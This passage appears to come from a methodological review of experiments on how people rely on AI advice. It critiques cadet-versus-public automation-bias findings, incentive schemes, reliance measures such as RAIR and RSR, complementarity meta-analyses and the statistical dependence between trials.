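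The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. The cadets got right AI advice on about 258 trials, and the paper counts 229 rejections. But people can reject advice only if it contradicts them. If the cadets had guessed, right advice would have contradicted their first answer about 129 times, and they probably did much better than guessing. Most of the 229 therefore seem to be trials on which the cadet was already right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer. The same argument applies to the public's 718 rejections.

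Both groups' rates are close to 50%, the maximum possible with this way of counting when half of the advice is correct. Their similarity is therefore almost no evidence about whether cadets and the public are equally reluctant to accept good advice. The researchers would have to test that by counting only the trials in which correct advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

### Were the public biased or guessing?

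There were only two possible answers, so the public's 52% on the practice cases was close to chance. The full sample of 9,000 did little better, averaging 2.65 out of 5. Participants learned the right answer after each practice case, so many knew they were bad at the task. Someone who is guessing has no reason to keep her first answer, and it is sensible for her to follow an adviser she believes has been tested extensively. Following the adviser was therefore probably reasonable for many participants, although Kahn and colleagues call the resulting errors "automation bias".

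Horowitz and Kahn's results support this explanation. People who got every practice case wrong switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, while those who got every case right switched after about 18%.

The public also had fewer opportunities to make this error because they were less skilled, and a participant can switch to a wrong answer only if her first answer was right. If both groups were as accurate on the timed cases as in practice, the public gave up about 35% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the cadets about 10%. Correcting for opportunity therefore widens the gap between the groups, but it doesn't show whether trust in AI or uncertainty about the aircraft caused it.

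Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. After these adjustments, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's, and practice scores made no significant difference. But the practice scores were based on only five two-way choices, so they measure skill poorly. If everyone had guessed, the scores would have had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The public's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, so most of the variation was probably luck. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the effect of skill.

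Another difficulty is that the advice was random. Every adviser was right about half of the time, whatever its description, so anyone who could identify aircraft did best to ignore all the advice. Across all kinds of advice, cadets switched 14% of the time and the public 23%. A group that was merely stubborn would also have followed wrong advice less often.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their trust to an adviser's reliability. The cadets responded reasonably to the description, but doing so could not make their answers more accurate, because the advisers described as better tested were no more reliable.

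The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI chatbots became common in those years. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed, that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much either, and that the cadets' training was the most important difference between the groups. The first reply is convincing about people's ability to identify aircraft, but not about their willingness to follow an AI. The researchers accept that some of the cadets' greater knowledge of AI came from those three years. Surveying a few hundred members of the public in 2025 would have done much to settle how far the time gap affected the comparison.

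Nationality could also matter, since the members of the public came from nine countries and the model did not adjust for country. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of the 529 invited took part, in return for a little course credit.

The gap in over-reliance is still unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is 15% to 21% for the public and 4% to 12% for the cadets. But the experiment can't show that military training caused the difference, because participants weren't randomly assigned to receive it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), therefore overstates the finding.

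The comparison does show that the public were poor stand-ins for these cadets. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect a difference on this task, yet the cadets were 25 points more accurate in practice. A researcher who has to use the public could train them until they are about as accurate as the professionals. If the public still followed more wrong advice than the professionals did, lack of skill would be a less likely explanation.

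### Errors of omission

Following wrong advice is an error of commission. People can also make errors of omission, failing to act because the system did not alert them. An operator who assumes the system will warn her might miss an enemy aircraft that she would have noticed without it.

The aircraft experiment could not measure such errors. Participants always examined the aircraft and answered before the adviser responded, so they could not rely on the adviser to examine it for them. On control trials, they learned that their team was out of reach, which is different from having a working system that raises no alarm. They also could not revise their answers on those trials, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

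Measuring errors of omission requires an adviser that monitors for threats and sometimes misses one. Some participants work with this adviser and others work without it. If those with the adviser overlook more of the threats it misses than those without it, the extra misses are errors of omission. Participants with the adviser must know that it is switched on, and they should see its output before they answer.

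### Professionals do not always rely less on AI

Wolczynski and colleagues write that professionals usually follow advice less than the public does, and cite a study in which professional forecasters made themselves less accurate by discounting an algorithm's advice. If professionals always followed advice less, researchers could adjust for the difference.

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) found the reverse in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. They asked 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives in X-rays of bags. Half of each group had an automated aid that was 75% reliable. The screeners agreed with 76% of its alerts and the students with 58%.

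This doesn't necessarily mean the screeners trusted the aid more, because nobody gave an answer before seeing the alert, and a screener who agreed may already have spotted the knife herself. The two groups also gave the aid similar trust ratings. The aid made the students significantly better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, but not the screeners, who were already much better at it. A study with students alone would have suggested a benefit that screeners may not get. But the evidence that the groups benefited differently is only suggestive (p = 0.06), because each combination of group and aid had just 15 people.

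Even two military samples can give different impressions. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the personnel approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The West Point cadets treated human and AI advice much the same.

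The two studies measured different things. Preferring a human source does not show that someone can recognise wrong advice from an AI. The tasks also differed, since identifying an aircraft has a right answer, while approving a strike involves a moral judgement about civilian deaths.

Military participants can be stand-ins too. The cadets were not yet officers, and Michael Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Researchers would have to test experienced officers before generalising to them. Senior officers could also over-rely on AI, since Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

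Participants can also differ in their knowledge of AI, which Lai and colleagues treat as separate from knowledge of the job. Expertise in the job seems to affect how people use AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often delegated the work and copied the result. A study that uses novices as stand-ins for experts may therefore test a different way of working with the AI. Researchers should report participants' experience with both the job and AI.

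### What professionals cost in sample size

Suppose people's over-reliance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the conventional significance threshold, a researcher needs about 100 people in each group. If she can find only 25 professionals per group, the difference has to be about 20 points for her to have the same chance. Many useful improvements to an adviser will reduce over-reliance by less than that.

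However, a study may need several stand-ins to replace each professional, because professionals' performance at their own job tends to vary less from person to person. In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, accuracy varied about twice as much among online workers as among factory workers. Matching the statistical precision obtained with the 48 factory workers would have taken about 180 online workers. Since only half of the online recruits entered the final sample, the researchers would have had to recruit about 360.

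This advantage is smaller when the outcome is a rare mistake. Kahn and colleagues' result for cadets is based on only 20 errors. The cadets made few mistakes, but the design also used their time inefficiently by spreading ten cases over nine conditions and two levels of difficulty. As a result, the average cadet saw wrong AI advice on an easier case only about once.

If all ten cases had been easier ones with AI advice, and half of that advice had been wrong, each cadet would have contributed five trials with wrong AI advice on an easier case. About 50 cadets would then have supplied as many of these trials as the 236 did. Those trials would have provided slightly less information, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers would also have lost the comparison with human advice.

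When professionals are scarce, it is better to test fewer conditions and give each person more cases. Researchers can use stand-ins to find confusing instructions and discard weak designs, then test the main comparison on professionals. Comparing each professional with and without the AI, as the study of 227 radiologists did, also reduces the number of participants needed. An employer's cooperation can help with recruitment and make the sample more representative. Senoner and colleagues tested everyone available on one factory shift, so they did not rely on the workers most interested in AI.

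Recruiting more stand-ins cannot make up for a shortage of professionals when an experiment tests whether the two groups respond differently. In the inspection task, the heatmap helped factory workers 1.4 points more than it helped online workers (95% confidence interval about −4 to 7). With just 48 factory workers, even an unlimited number of online workers would have reduced the margin of error only from about 5.5 points to 4.3.

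## Setting pay and making the stakes felt

A participant who misses a tumour in an old X-ray doesn't risk harming a patient or damaging their reputation, as a radiologist would, so pay has to stand in for those consequences. Experimental economists call this the induced-value method. They attach money to each outcome so that participants face trade-offs like the ones under study. *A Laboratory Experiment on Using Different Financial-Incentivization Schemes in Software-Engineering Experimentation* (2022) applies the method to people looking for bugs in code. A flat €10 imitates a fixed wage, and a reward for finding every bug imitates the satisfaction of reaching a goal.

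### How pay changes the best strategy

Suppose cases have two possible answers, the adviser is right 70% of the time, and a participant who works a case out for herself is right 80% of the time. Their errors are unrelated. Working a case out takes 20 seconds longer than copying the adviser, which costs her 5 cents if she values her time at $9 an hour. The table shows her expected earnings per case, in cents, after subtracting that cost. In the last row, she competes with nine people who all copy the adviser, one case decides the winner, and people who tie share the prize.

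| Scheme | Copy the adviser | Work the case out | Choose the opposite answer without looking | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 0 | −5 | 0 | Whatever is quickest |
| 30 cents per right answer | 21 | 19 | 9 | Copy |
| 30 cents per right answer, minus 30 per error | 12 | 13 | −12 | Work it out |
| $3 for the best of ten people | 30 | 86 | 90 | Choose the opposite |

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the rule behind the two bonus rows. Someone who cares only about earnings accepts the advice when

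P(adviser right) ≥ P(person right) − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

With the 30-cent bonus alone, the last term is 5/30, so she copies the adviser unless she is more accurate by at least 17 percentage points. Adding the loss reduces that margin to 8 points. Over-relying on advice can therefore be rational, and a study with tiny bonuses may mostly show that checking wasn't worth the effort.

A prize rewards participants for taking risks. If a participant copies the adviser like everyone else, she gets a tenth of the prize, but if she contradicts it, she has a 30% chance of winning all of it. Over 40 cases, someone who is right 80% of the time would usually beat the copiers by working carefully, so mainly people who can't do better than the adviser would be tempted to gamble.

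A bonus for each correct answer rewards speed when participants judge as many cases as they can in a fixed time. Suppose the bonus is 30 cents, and a participant takes 10 seconds to copy the AI's answer or 30 seconds to work a case out herself. In ten minutes she could copy 60 answers, get 42 right and earn $12.60, or work out 20 cases, get 16 right and earn $4.80. If each error lost her 30 cents, copying would still pay twice as much. Working cases out would pay better only if the loss were at least 56 cents. A researcher who overlooked this could mistake a sensible response to the pay for an effect of time pressure on judgement.

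Losses also matter when people may decline to answer. In some of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing, so answering paid only for people who were more than 50% sure. Mentioning these stakes only at the start did not significantly increase abstentions. When the researchers repeated them before every question, abstentions among people who could consult an AI rose from 2% to 8%, though the researchers had also stopped asking for confidence ratings, which may have contributed. These participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without stakes. The advice was wrong and they were right only 16% of the time, so they stood to lose about 6 cents per question by not abstaining.

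### What bonuses do in practice

Bonuses do not always improve decisions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time without an accuracy bonus and 68.9% with one. Raters who had search results and evidence from an AI were right 73.3% of the time without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Neither difference was significant, and the bonus did not reduce over-reliance.

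Pay can also change how much people use advice. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) had almost 1,500 people estimate prices. Performance pay and a tournament both made people work longer and rely more on the algorithm than fixed pay did. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, a summary of the same project, cites two older studies in which financial incentives seemed to encourage unproductive effort rather than use of the algorithm. Researchers therefore can't assume that higher pay makes participants rely less on advice.

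Holstein and colleagues tried paying for independence directly. They gave 180 online workers five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, people could accept the AI's answer or classify it themselves.

| | 6p for any right answer | 3p, plus 3p for a right answer of one's own | 3p, plus 6p for a right answer of one's own when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
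| Chose to classify the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Some participants admitted that they classified images themselves just to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. The figures in the middle row overstate how common this was, because people who classify more images themselves will also agree with the AI more often, even if they aren't doing it for the bonus.

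The paper reports the differences in accuracy as highly significant, which is doubtful. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, that should give a t-value of about 0.5, but the paper reports 5.04. The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer, but the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

### Haduong and Smith's test of a financial loss

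Haduong and Smith tested a financial loss as well as the bonus deadline in their hotel-review experiment. Each participant judged eight reviews with the deadline, eight with a plain bonus of 50 cents per right answer, and eight under "payment pressure", which kept the 50-cent bonus but deducted 80 cents per error. The AI was wrong on half the reviews.

When people could lose money, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but they did not use the advice better. Among those who saw a language model's explanation, the share who kept a right answer against wrong advice fell by about 8% (p = 0.016 after correction for multiple tests). They also corrected fewer of their own mistakes after right advice. Among those who saw no explanation, the share who kept a right answer against wrong advice fell by about 6%. It did not fall among those who saw the words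 behind the AI's prediction highlighted, and they made more use of right advice. The risk of losing money hardly changed overall accuracy, whereas time pressure lowered it slightly.

The extra care may not have helped because the reviews and the advice gave participants little useful information. People typically identify fake reviews in this dataset 55% of the time, and advice that is right half the time adds nothing. At 55% accuracy, a participant under payment pressure would lose an average of 8.5 cents per review and would need to be right 62% of the time to break even. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how a possible loss affects people who know how to do their job.

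The loss was also milder than it looked, because mistakes only reduced a bonus. Haduong and Smith guaranteed participants $20 an hour, and participants averaged $33 after bonuses. Guaranteeing pay is the right way to treat participants, but it limits how much pressure a researcher can create with money.

Payment pressure also widened the gap between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30, so the experiment can't separate fear of loss from higher stakes. To separate them, a researcher could pay one group 50 cents for each right answer over 40 cases, and give another group $20 at the start and deduct 50 cents for each error. Both groups would earn the same for the same answers, and only the description of the pay would differ.

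### The Incentive-Tuning framework

Readers often can't tell how pay affected a study. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers about online workers making decisions with AI. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, 52 a bonus and 47 both, while eight did not mention pay at all. Most gave no reason for the amounts. Only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results, and five described how the researchers explained the pay to participants. The review covers papers up to November 2023, so practice may have improved since.

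Similar-looking bonuses can create very different incentives. In one study in the review, anyone who scored above 65% got $5. If the adviser were right on exactly 32 of 40 cases, a participant could guarantee herself that bonus by copying the adviser every time. In another study, participants got $1 if they were right on one randomly chosen case. Over 40 cases, that makes each right answer worth 2.5 cents on average.

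The framework has five steps. Researchers decide what the pay is meant to achieve, set a fair base rate, design any bonus, ask participants what they thought of the pay, and consider how it may have influenced the results. It comes with a template for reporting these choices.

Kaur and colleagues apply the framework, on paper, to a trip-planning study that paid £8 an hour plus 20p for each accurate answer. They consider a larger bonus for being right when the AI is wrong, which would discourage blind copying, but reject it because it would have changed the reliance the study was meant to measure. This is also a reason not to use Holstein and colleagues' bonuses in any study that isn't about pay.

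The framework is a good checklist, but it gives no guidance on how large a bonus should be, and researchers can't tell from applying it on paper whether different pay would have changed a study's results. Before the pilot, a researcher should also work out what someone would earn by always copying the adviser, by guessing, or by working carefully. If careful work doesn't earn the most, she should change the scheme, unless the real job has the same problem. She should then explain the pay in the tutorial, check in the quiz that participants understand it, and use the same scheme in every group.

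### Interest and described stakes

People also work hard at things they enjoy. In *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, Haduong (2025) argues that participants behave more realistically when they are immersed in a task and interested in it for its own sake. To study teamwork, she built a tower-defence game in which three or four players share limited resources to protect a base, partly because people might want to play it anyway. For a study of AI answers to questions about recipes, she recruited people already familiar with recipes so that they could imagine the consequences of a bad answer.

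Haduong is more cautious about role-play. In one well-known dataset, people pretended to be travel agents and their customers, and the conversations were too unrealistic to transfer to real settings. She suggests a story might help people identify with their role. Her studies are examples of immersive design more than tests of whether immersion helps. An enjoyable game can make people care about winning without making them careful, and players may take risks for fun that they would avoid at work.

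Merely describing the stakes can change people's answers. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, participants acted as managers and assigned projects to a human worker or an AI. They knew how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers calculated how many points of enjoyment it took to offset one percentage point of accuracy.

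| Description of the project | Participants | Enjoyment points per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes not mentioned | 200 | 3.46 |
| Low stakes | 600, who saw all three labels | 2.96 |
| Medium stakes | The same 600 | 4.03 |
| High stakes | The same 600 | 6.11 |

To offset a 10-point advantage in the AI's accuracy, the worker's enjoyment had to be about 30 points higher on a low-stakes project and 61 points higher on a high-stakes one. When the researchers did not mention stakes, people chose as if the stakes were between low and medium. A researcher who leaves the stakes out of her instructions may therefore get decisions suited to a fairly unimportant job.

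However, everyone earned a flat $12 an hour whatever they chose. People's responses to the labels show that they think accuracy should count for more when a project matters, but not that they would work harder or feel pressure. Seeing all three labels in one session may also have encouraged people to treat them differently. A researcher could compare described stakes with financial ones by randomly varying both the label and the size of a bonus.

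### What pay cannot reproduce

Researchers can set pay to reflect how much worse one mistake is than another, even though they can't reproduce the real stakes. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, they can deduct 50 cents for a miss and 5 cents for a false alarm. To maximise her expected earnings, a participant should then report the disease whenever its probability is above 1 in 11. The threshold would be the same if both deductions were a million times larger. However, the experiment can't show whether she would stay as calm with a patient's life at risk.

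Liability is harder to imitate because blame may depend on what the AI recommended. A doctor may find it harder to defend overriding a correct warning than accepting a wrong reading, which would give her a reason to follow advice she doubts. An ordinary accuracy bonus treats the two errors alike. A researcher could deduct more for errors that come from overriding correct advice, but she would need evidence of how hospitals or courts assign blame.

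A mistake at work can also harm a professional's reputation in later jobs, whereas a participant's losses end with the session. The Upwork experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* came closer to reproducing this risk, because workers knew that an evaluator would advise on a second job offer. Colleagues matter too, since they may notice a mistake, cover for it or remember it. The main victim of a bad decision at work is often someone else. Researchers could make mistakes affect another person by donating to charity for each right answer, though a smaller donation is much less serious than an injured patient.

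Testing two sizes of bonus shows whether behaviour changes with the stakes, but only within the range the researcher can afford. Kaur and colleagues quote a finding that the amount at stake did not affect laypeople's trust in a model, "at least for the limited range of stakes used". If raising a bonus from 10 cents to $1 doesn't change over-reliance, small changes in pay probably don't matter much for that task, but the result doesn't show whether a surgeon facing a lawsuit would behave the same way.

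## Measuring reliance and analysing the data

For each trial, the researcher has a row of data containing the advice, the final answer, the right answer and, if she collected it, the first answer. She can calculate several measures of reliance from these rows, and which of two screens looks better often depends on the measure she uses.

### Seven measures on one set of trials

Suppose a participant using screen A judges 40 yes-or-no cases. The adviser is right on 32 of them, and her first answers are right on 26. Another participant gives the same first answers but uses screen B, which presents the advice more forcefully.

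| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer matches the advice, screen A | Final answer matches the advice, screen B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These trials give the following results:

| Measure | Formula | Screen A | Screen B | Needs a locked first answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
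| Accuracy | Right final answers / all cases | 30/40 = 75% | 32/40 = 80% | No |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the advice / all cases | 32/40 = 80% | 38/40 = 95% | No |
| Switching | Final answers that differ from the first / all cases | 8/40 = 20% | 14/40 = 35% | Yes |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice followed / all wrong advice | 5/8 = 63% | 7/8 = 88% | No |
| Under-reliance rate | Right advice rejected / all right advice | 5/32 = 16% | 1/32 = 3% | No |
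| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 6/11 = 55% | 10/11 = 91% | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% | Yes |

Screen B does better on accuracy, under-reliance and RAIR, while screen A does better on over-reliance and RSR. Agreement and switching don't show which screen is better, because they don't depend on whether the advice was right. A researcher who reported only over-reliance would recommend screen A, although screen B produced more right answers. With screen A, people followed wrong advice two fewer times but rejected right advice four more times, so it would be the better choice if following wrong advice did more than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice.

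In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which count only cases where the person and the adviser disagreed at first. They saw an ethical difference between an adviser that talks someone into a mistake and one that repeats a mistake the person had already made.

That difference can reverse the ranking of two screens. Suppose someone using a third screen is right at first on only two of the eight cases with wrong advice, and keeps both answers. Her over-reliance rate is 6/8, or 75%, which is worse than screen A's, but her RSR is 100%, which is better. The over-reliance rate includes the six cases she got wrong before seeing the advice, while RSR counts only the mistakes that the advice caused.

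Because RSR leaves out so many trials, someone who was wrong at first on all eight cases with wrong advice would have no RSR. The method of averaging also affects the result. If one person keeps her only right answer and another keeps none of four, the average of their two rates is 50%, but together they kept one right answer in five, or 20%. The researcher should decide in advance which figure to report.

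Papers also use different names for the same behaviour. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three classification schemes. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and 10 reported RAIR, so readers should check each study's formula before comparing results.

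### Weight of advice

If participants give numbers, such as the percentage chance that a borrower will repay a loan, the researcher can measure how far the advice moved them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

As in the pathology study, 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting the AI's figure. Suppose that on four of the 40 cases the adviser gave an 80% chance of "yes", and the participant gave these estimates:

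| First estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Switched from "no" to "yes"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.5 | Yes |
| 20% | 44% | 0.4 | No |
| 70% | 80% | 1.0 | No |
| 78% | 74% | −2.0 | No |

The advice influenced her on the second and third cases, which a count of switches would miss. But the measure is unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. In the fourth case she moved only four points, yet that case pulls the average weight down to about zero. If the researcher raises negative weights to 0, as many do, the average becomes 0.48. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and the researcher has to leave the trial out. Weight of advice also requires a locked first answer, and like switching, it doesn't show whether following the advice was wise.

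### Comparing the team with the person and the AI

In the example, the person alone scores 65% and the AI alone scores 80%. With either screen, the person scores higher than 65% but does not beat the AI alone, so neither screen achieves complementarity. Whether the AI "helped" therefore depends on the baseline. If the law requires a human decision, comparing the result with the person alone is enough. If the organisation could let the AI decide, the combination has to beat whichever of the two scores higher alone.

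In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

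The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

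Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the adviser. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options produced losses (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something showed a gain (g = 0.19) that could be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

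A much larger update has since found the same loss. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and screen studies of generative AI and extract their data. Almost none of these studies were in the earlier analysis. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments had also tested the AI alone. The two analyses have overlapping intervals and cover different studies, so the update doesn't show that teamwork has got worse since 2024.

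The update also found that online crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, and that explanations were associated with larger gains, which the 2024 analysis had not found. These comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways, so they can't establish causes. The researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI agent also audited the work. They excluded simple predictive models and simulated advisers, and so left out many designs that experimenters use to study AI advice.

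Sometimes a person and an AI adviser together cannot beat the better of the two alone. In the 40-case example, both are wrong on three cases, so someone who always chose correctly between their answers would score 37. If all eight of the adviser's errors fell among the 14 cases that the person also got wrong, the maximum would be 32, the same as the AI alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how human and AI errors must be correlated for a combination to help. In tests on real forecasting questions, current models did not naturally meet these conditions, and prompting them to make different errors from people had limited success. Researchers should check the overlap in errors in a pilot before they blame participants for a lack of complementarity.

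When the AI's and people's scores are close, using the higher one as the baseline also makes the baseline slightly too high. Suppose both are truly 70% accurate, the AI's score is known exactly, and the average for people has a standard error of 3 points. The higher score will then be 71.2% on average. Reporting comparisons with each score separately avoids this problem.

### When a participant is wrong

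Following wrong advice can be a good decision. Suppose a participant knows that she is right on 65% of cases and the adviser on 80%, and nothing on the screen helps her tell when the adviser is wrong. Her best policy is to follow the advice every time, which would give her an over-reliance rate of 100%.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers should judge a decision by the information the participant had, not by its outcome. Their example is someone who sees a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. If the person loses 2 points for carrying it and 10 for getting wet, and the chance of rain is 30%, leaving it at home loses an average of 3 points. Taking it is therefore right even if the day stays dry. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the same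 criticism of studies that count "incorrect switches" by outcome.

On this view, researchers can attribute poor performance to bias only if an ideal reasoner could have worked out the best decision from what participants were given. For an experiment with an AI adviser, participants need to know:

- which outcomes are possible and how common each one is
- how the information on the screen, including the advice, relates to those outcomes
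- which answers they can give
- how the researcher will score each answer.

The second item is the hardest, because nobody can describe every combination of facts and predictions. Hullman and colleagues accept a set of example cases with the right answers as an approximation. They also require researchers to use the same scoring rule to pay participants and to evaluate them. If a researcher pays a fixed bonus for each right answer but in her analysis treats a missed disease as ten times worse than a false alarm, participants who maximise their pay will look biased.

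Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

People at work often don't know how accurate their software is, so a study that tells them is less realistic. A researcher can leave this information out and still report that people followed 63% of wrong advice, or that one screen led to fewer errors than another. But under the criterion, she can't conclude that they reasoned badly.

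### Relying too much or failing to tell good advice from bad

Guo and colleagues use a similar standard to separate two reasons for poor performance. Someone may follow the adviser too often or too rarely overall, or follow it about the right number of times but on the wrong cases. The usual definition of over-reliance mixes these up and can lead to contradictions. If a team does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little, yet most of the team's errors may have come from accepting wrong advice.

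Their reliance level is the share of initial disagreements on which the participant ended up with the AI's answer. The 40-case example had 16 initial disagreements. The participant with screen A ended up with the AI's answer on 8 of them (50%), and the participant with screen B did so on 14 (88%).

To find the right level, we need to know what the participants could have used to tell good advice from bad. Suppose the adviser labels each recommendation "sure" or "unsure", and the participants know what the labels mean:

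| Label | Disagreements | Adviser right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Unsure | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The best policy is to follow the adviser when it is sure and keep the first answer when it is unsure. This gets 13 of the 16 disagreements right. Adding the 21 cases on which both were right from the start gives 34, which Guo and colleagues call the benchmark. The appropriate reliance level is 10/16, or 63%. Always following the adviser scores 32, which is the baseline because it beats always following the person.

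The participant with screen A followed the adviser on 8 disagreements. If she had chosen those 8 as well as possible, all of them would have been "sure" cases, and she would have scored an average of 32.4. The gap between 34 and 32.4 is her reliance loss, because it comes from following the adviser too rarely. She actually scored 30, and the further gap of 2.4 is her discrimination loss, because it comes from following the adviser on the wrong cases. The same calculation for screen B gives a different picture:

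| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (63% is appropriate) | 50% | 88% |
| Best score possible at that level | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| Actual score | 30 | 32 |
| Reliance loss | 1.6 cases | 1.3 cases |
| Discrimination loss | 2.4 cases | 0.7 cases |

Most of the loss with screen A comes from poor discrimination, so the designer might make the labels clearer or encourage people to think about them. Most of the loss with screen B comes from following the adviser too often, so telling people how accurate it is might help more.

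Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline to make studies comparable. In this example, the gap is only two cases. When the gap is close to zero, the division makes trivial losses look enormous, so the losses are worth reporting in cases or points too. The benchmark also depends on which clues the researcher includes. If she searches dozens of features in a small dataset, she may find patterns that no participant could have known, and the discrimination loss will be too large.

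### Trials that depend on one another

Eight hundred answers from 100 people contain less information than 800 answers from 800 people. Someone who follows wrong advice once will probably do so again, so her second answer is partly predictable from her first. When a researcher compares separate groups, the variance of each group's average is larger than it would be with independent trials by a factor of

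1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation between one person's trials

With eight wrong recommendations per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.4, so the 800 trials are worth about 333 independent ones. If the researcher ignores this, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time will give one about 21% of the time.

The simplest way to deal with dependence between one person's answers is to calculate one score per person and compare the averages. This doesn't deal with dependence between different people's answers to the same case. If everyone sees the same eight wrong recommendations and two of them are unusually convincing, the results may not hold for a different eight. A mixed-effects model with separate terms for participants and cases accounts for both kinds of dependence, as do standard errors clustered by participant and case.

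A harder problem arises when earlier cases change how a person responds to later ones, because the average can then be misleading. Raji and Liu analysed this problem using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk scores for defendants with even case numbers but not for those with odd ones. A judge who sees the score only half the time may never get used to it, and may ignore it more than she would if she always saw it.

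In one of their models, the chance that a judge follows the algorithm when the two disagree is b + a × (the share of her earlier cases that had a score). Suppose b is 0.3 and a is 0.4, and judges who always followed the algorithm would impose cash bail 20 percentage points more often. If each judge sees scores on half of her cases, she follows the algorithm 50% of the time when a score is available, and the measured effect is 10 points. If one judge always sees scores and another never does, the first follows the algorithm 70% of the time, and the measured effect is 14 points. A court that plans to show scores on every case needs the 14-point estimate.

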